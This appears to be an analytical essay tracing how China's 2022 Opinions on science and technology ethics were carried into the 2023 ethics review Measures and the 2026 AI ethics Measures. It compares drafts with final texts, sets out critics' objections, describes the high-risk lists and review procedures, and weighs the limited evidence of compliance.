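China Daily reported that penalties could go as far as "banning offenders from conducting future studies". That fits the July 2021 draft better than the final text, which bars offenders only from state-funded work. The reporter may have used the draft or may have shortened a long sentence. The difference matters to privately funded scientists, whom the final text's penalty would barely affect.

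Zeng praised the Opinions for making ethics a "compulsory content" of degree courses. The July draft did make it compulsory, but the final text uses the word "important" instead. He cannot have relied on the draft alone, because he also quotes the rule that joint projects must pass review in each partner's country, which the draft lacked. He may have seen a version from between July and March, or his English translator may have chosen too strong a word. The Hastings Center credits the Opinions with the creation of a task force on ethics teaching in universities.

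Dai also overstated the layers of review. He said high-risk proposals would face several rounds of review by local regulatory agencies after the institution's own committee. The Opinions provide for experts to re-examine the committee's decisions on these proposals, and the later rules set up a single expert panel for each case.

Zeng thought the rule on joint projects was "a big deal" because foreign researchers could no longer do work in China that their home countries considered too risky. That is true of formal partnerships, but the rule does not seem to cover a foreign scientist who is employed by a Chinese university and has no partner abroad.

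Zeng took a more cautious position on AI than the officials did. He wanted review committees for high-risk applications as soon as possible, but thought it "debatable" whether low-risk AI research needed full review yet, and suggested a filing system instead. None of this early commentary repeated the warning against over-extending ethics, though Zeng's doubt about low-risk research came closest.

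### Vague wording, public participation and private money

Nature reported on 27 April 2022, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that researchers mostly welcomed the Opinions but some doubted they would prevent another scandal. Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, said the document was typical of official statements, full of lofty principles but with "often kind of vague words".

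Nie was right about the text as it stood in 2022. In October 2023, 顾 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun took much the same view, describing the Opinions and the other early documents as broad guidance with few operable rules. The 2023 Measures, published on 8 October, supplied many of the missing rules. According to the official Chinese text, an ethics committee needs at least seven members, including people from outside the institution. Five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. The committee normally has 30 days to decide and must check on approved work at least once a year.

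But the 2023 Measures still do not define "sensitive" research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had published a useful definition a year earlier, in measures that cover only its own institutes. Its definition includes work that uses human genes, embryos, biological samples or personal data, or that might affect people's autonomy in making decisions. Most AI research on people would count as sensitive under that definition.

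Joy Zhang, who directs a centre for the study of global science at the University of Kent, argued in BioNews in 2024 that public participation in the Opinions amounts to transparency and data sharing, and that the public has no part in deciding which research should go ahead. The later rules do little to change this. Under the 2023 Measures anyone may report a violation, and committees must include experts in ethics and law, but they need not include a patient or other lay member. The national register exists to help government departments supervise research. The 2026 AI Measures mention public participation in an article on publicity and education.

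Later rules addressed more of her criticism about private money. In *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* (Times Higher Education, April 2023), she said that research funded by companies, philanthropists or crowdfunding fell outside the regulators' reach. She was discussing health-sector rules from February 2023. The 2023 Measures, which came out later, apply whatever the source of funds. They cover companies, and they require a person with no employer to commission an existing committee to review the work. If an organisation under suspicion has no department above it, the provincial science authority investigates, which removes one of the problems that private companies posed under the Opinions.

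Readers of English may miss the clause on people without an employer, because the version in the AGORA database, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), translates it as a clause about an organisation that "has no personnel".

Zhang's point about penalties still holds. The 2023 Measures list offences, including obtaining approval by fraud and forging approval documents, but leave the punishment to other laws, so they add no new penalty for researchers without a grant to lose. Ethics review procedures will also not resolve Zhang's other objection, that censorship had removed the He case from public discussion and so kept Chinese researchers from learning from it.

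### Putting the Opinions into practice, 2022 to 2024

The Academy quickly issued its own measures in October 2022, which barred any institute without a registered committee from taking on sensitive projects. This is a stronger incentive than anything in the Opinions. Registration lasts three years, and each institute must report annually. The Academy's Party group also gave its central ethics committee the four tasks, including review and regulation, that the July 2021 draft had assigned to the National Ethics Committee.

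The National Ethics Committee lost its status as a coordinating body of the State Council in March 2023, when a reorganisation of Party and state bodies turned it into what BioNews describes as an "academic expert committee". Zhang infers that the government considered the committee's mission complete. A simpler explanation is that the same reorganisation created a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, to coordinate science policy, so a second coordinator under the State Council was no longer needed. The ethics committee continued to work, and in 2024 it issued guidelines on human genome editing, which Zhang found noticeably more favourable to research than earlier policy. Zhai, one of the main authors, said the guidelines should "leave an opening" for future clinical research on human germline changes, which children inherit.

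The 2023 Measures reflect this lower status. The Ministry now coordinates supervision and publishes the list of high-risk activities, while the National Ethics Committee gives expert advice. The notice that introduced the rules records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission but does not mention the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission.

The list has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine:

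- synthesising new species with a major effect on human health, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing these to birth in an animal's womb;
- basic research that alters the genetic material of human eggs, sperm or early embryos;
- clinical research on implanted brain–computer interfaces for neurological and psychiatric disease.

The other three concern AI and related systems:

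- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

Unlike the others, the entry on public opinion has more to do with political control than with protecting research subjects. A developer of a popular chatbot or news feed could easily fall under it.

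For a listed project, the institution's committee reviews the work first. The local authority or industry department then convenes at least five experts from outside that committee to check whether its opinion was lawful and reasonable. Two-thirds of the experts must agree, normally within 30 days. The institution's committee then issues a final decision in line with the experts' decision and follows up on the project at least every six months. The expert review is not needed if the state already requires a permit for the work and makes ethics a condition of the permit.

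A company testing software for tired drivers could now use the list to judge whether it needed the second review. Software that only sounded an alarm was probably exempt, but software that took control of the car might count as a highly autonomous system in a setting with safety risks, which was on the list.

Provinces and cities followed in 2024. Shenzhen's plan of 9 November aims for organisations to fulfil their duties by June 2025, including setting up committees where the rules require them. It also excludes applicants who have breached ethical requirements from city grants and awards. The plan keeps the final text's wording on temporary bans and on teaching, so the city's officials were clearly working from the published version. But it still accepts the "guidance and supervision" of the National Ethics Committee, more than a year after the committee had become an advisory body. Chongqing's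 guidelines of 23 December also require review of activities connected with managing, developing, supplying and using AI. That looks broader than the national rules, which concentrate on research and development.

The Academy and Shenzhen both repeat the December 2021 phrase about development and security supporting each other. Neither repeats the warning against over-extending ethics, which is also missing from the 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures.

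### The 2026 AI Measures

The industry ministry and other bodies opened draft AI ethics rules to public comment on 7 August 2025. CSET's introduction to the translated draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the aim as protecting human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order". The final rules use the milder term "public order", listed alongside human dignity, health, the environment and sustainable development. Officials could interpret "public order" as broadly as CSET fears, but a committee's ordinary work under these rules is closer to a product safety review.

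Sources disagree on the date of the final version. The notice is dated 20 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* uses that date. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), dates its publication to 2 April. On 3 April, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the industry ministry's announcement, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* treats that day as the date of issue. The better publication date is therefore 2 April. The rules apply from the day of issue, which 段 and colleagues also give as 2 April. If the day of issue were instead the date on the notice, the rules would have applied almost two weeks before the public could read them.

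GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice with all ten signatories: the ministries of industry, education, science and agriculture, the health commission, the state planning agency, the central bank, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. Seven had also signed the 2023 Measures. The planning agency, the central bank and the internet regulator replaced two academies and the military's science and technology commission, which suggests that the government had come to see AI ethics as a matter for economic and internet regulation as well as research policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology still oversees research ethics in general, but the industry ministry now leads on AI.

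The Chinese text cites the Opinions in its first article. It adds privacy and control over AI systems to the five principles and gives committees much more specific questions. They must consider how developers chose the training data, whether users can intervene in the system, whether someone can use the logs to trace a fault, and whether the design prevents "algorithmic exploitation", a term often used about delivery platforms that push workers too hard. The rules do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the regulator, although Geopolitechs claims they do.

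| Promise in the Opinions | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk list | Seven entries | Three entries, repeating the 2023 wording |
| Registration of high-risk work | National platform, within 30 days of approval | Same platform, with data shared between ministries |
| Review for organisations without a committee | Another organisation's committee | A service centre supervised by government |
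| Review in emergencies | Normally within 72 hours | Same limit; 36 hours for the first review of listed projects |
| Certification | Encouraged | Encouraged for AI ethics management |

Service centres are the main practical addition. They let a small company send its ethics review to specialists and focus on its product. The rules bar a centre from carrying out both the first and second reviews of the same project, but they do not specify who pays the centre. A centre that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

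Zeng got part of what he had asked for in 2022. AI work with no more than everyday risk can go through a simplified review by two or more committee members. He had also suggested a filing system for low-risk research, but the rules use filing for higher-risk work instead. Recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services can skip the second review, by independent experts, if they are already subject to registration or filing that takes ethics into account. Explaining the rules in China Electronics News, the industry ministry presented this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption also means that independent experts may never review some of the most widely used AI products.

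The new penalty article refers to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, all of which allow fines. This gives regulators more power over private companies than the Opinions did. Still, a company that skipped its ethics review without mishandling any data might not have broken any of those three laws.

### Evidence of compliance

According to the industry ministry's explanation, AI companies in April 2026 still had inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and too few tools for governing ethics. In May the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Its tasks include refining provincial rules, guiding the creation of ethics committees and exploring how to build service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The Opinions had required ethics committees in 2022, but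 the government was still helping organisations to set them up four years later.

The Ministry should have better evidence than this, because organisations must register their committees within 30 days and report by 31 March each year. Officials could use these filings to count the committees and check which listed projects had gone through a second review. Xinhua's report on the pilot gives no such figures and mentions no punishments. Without this information, it is hard to know whether Feng's warning about perfunctory review has had any effect. 赵精武 found in 2025 that reviews were often a formality, which suggests that the warning has not had enough effect.

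Some measures promised in the Opinions took longer to appear. In August 2026 the authorities published guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, from algorithm development to clinical use, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026). On 27 November a national society for science and technology ethics opened at Fudan University in Shanghai, with the computer scientist Mei Hong as its first president. The Opinions had called for such a society in March 2022, according to Xinhua's Chinese report on the opening. The society is a scholarly association with no power to approve or stop research.

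Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the national sci-tech ethics society an important step in Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). At the society's first conference, she argued that the field had enough consensus but too little action, according to 刘垠 (2026) in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*. She said technology was changing faster than the rules, and ethical principles were hard to apply because they lacked concrete standards. Nie had made a similar complaint from New Zealand four and a half years earlier.
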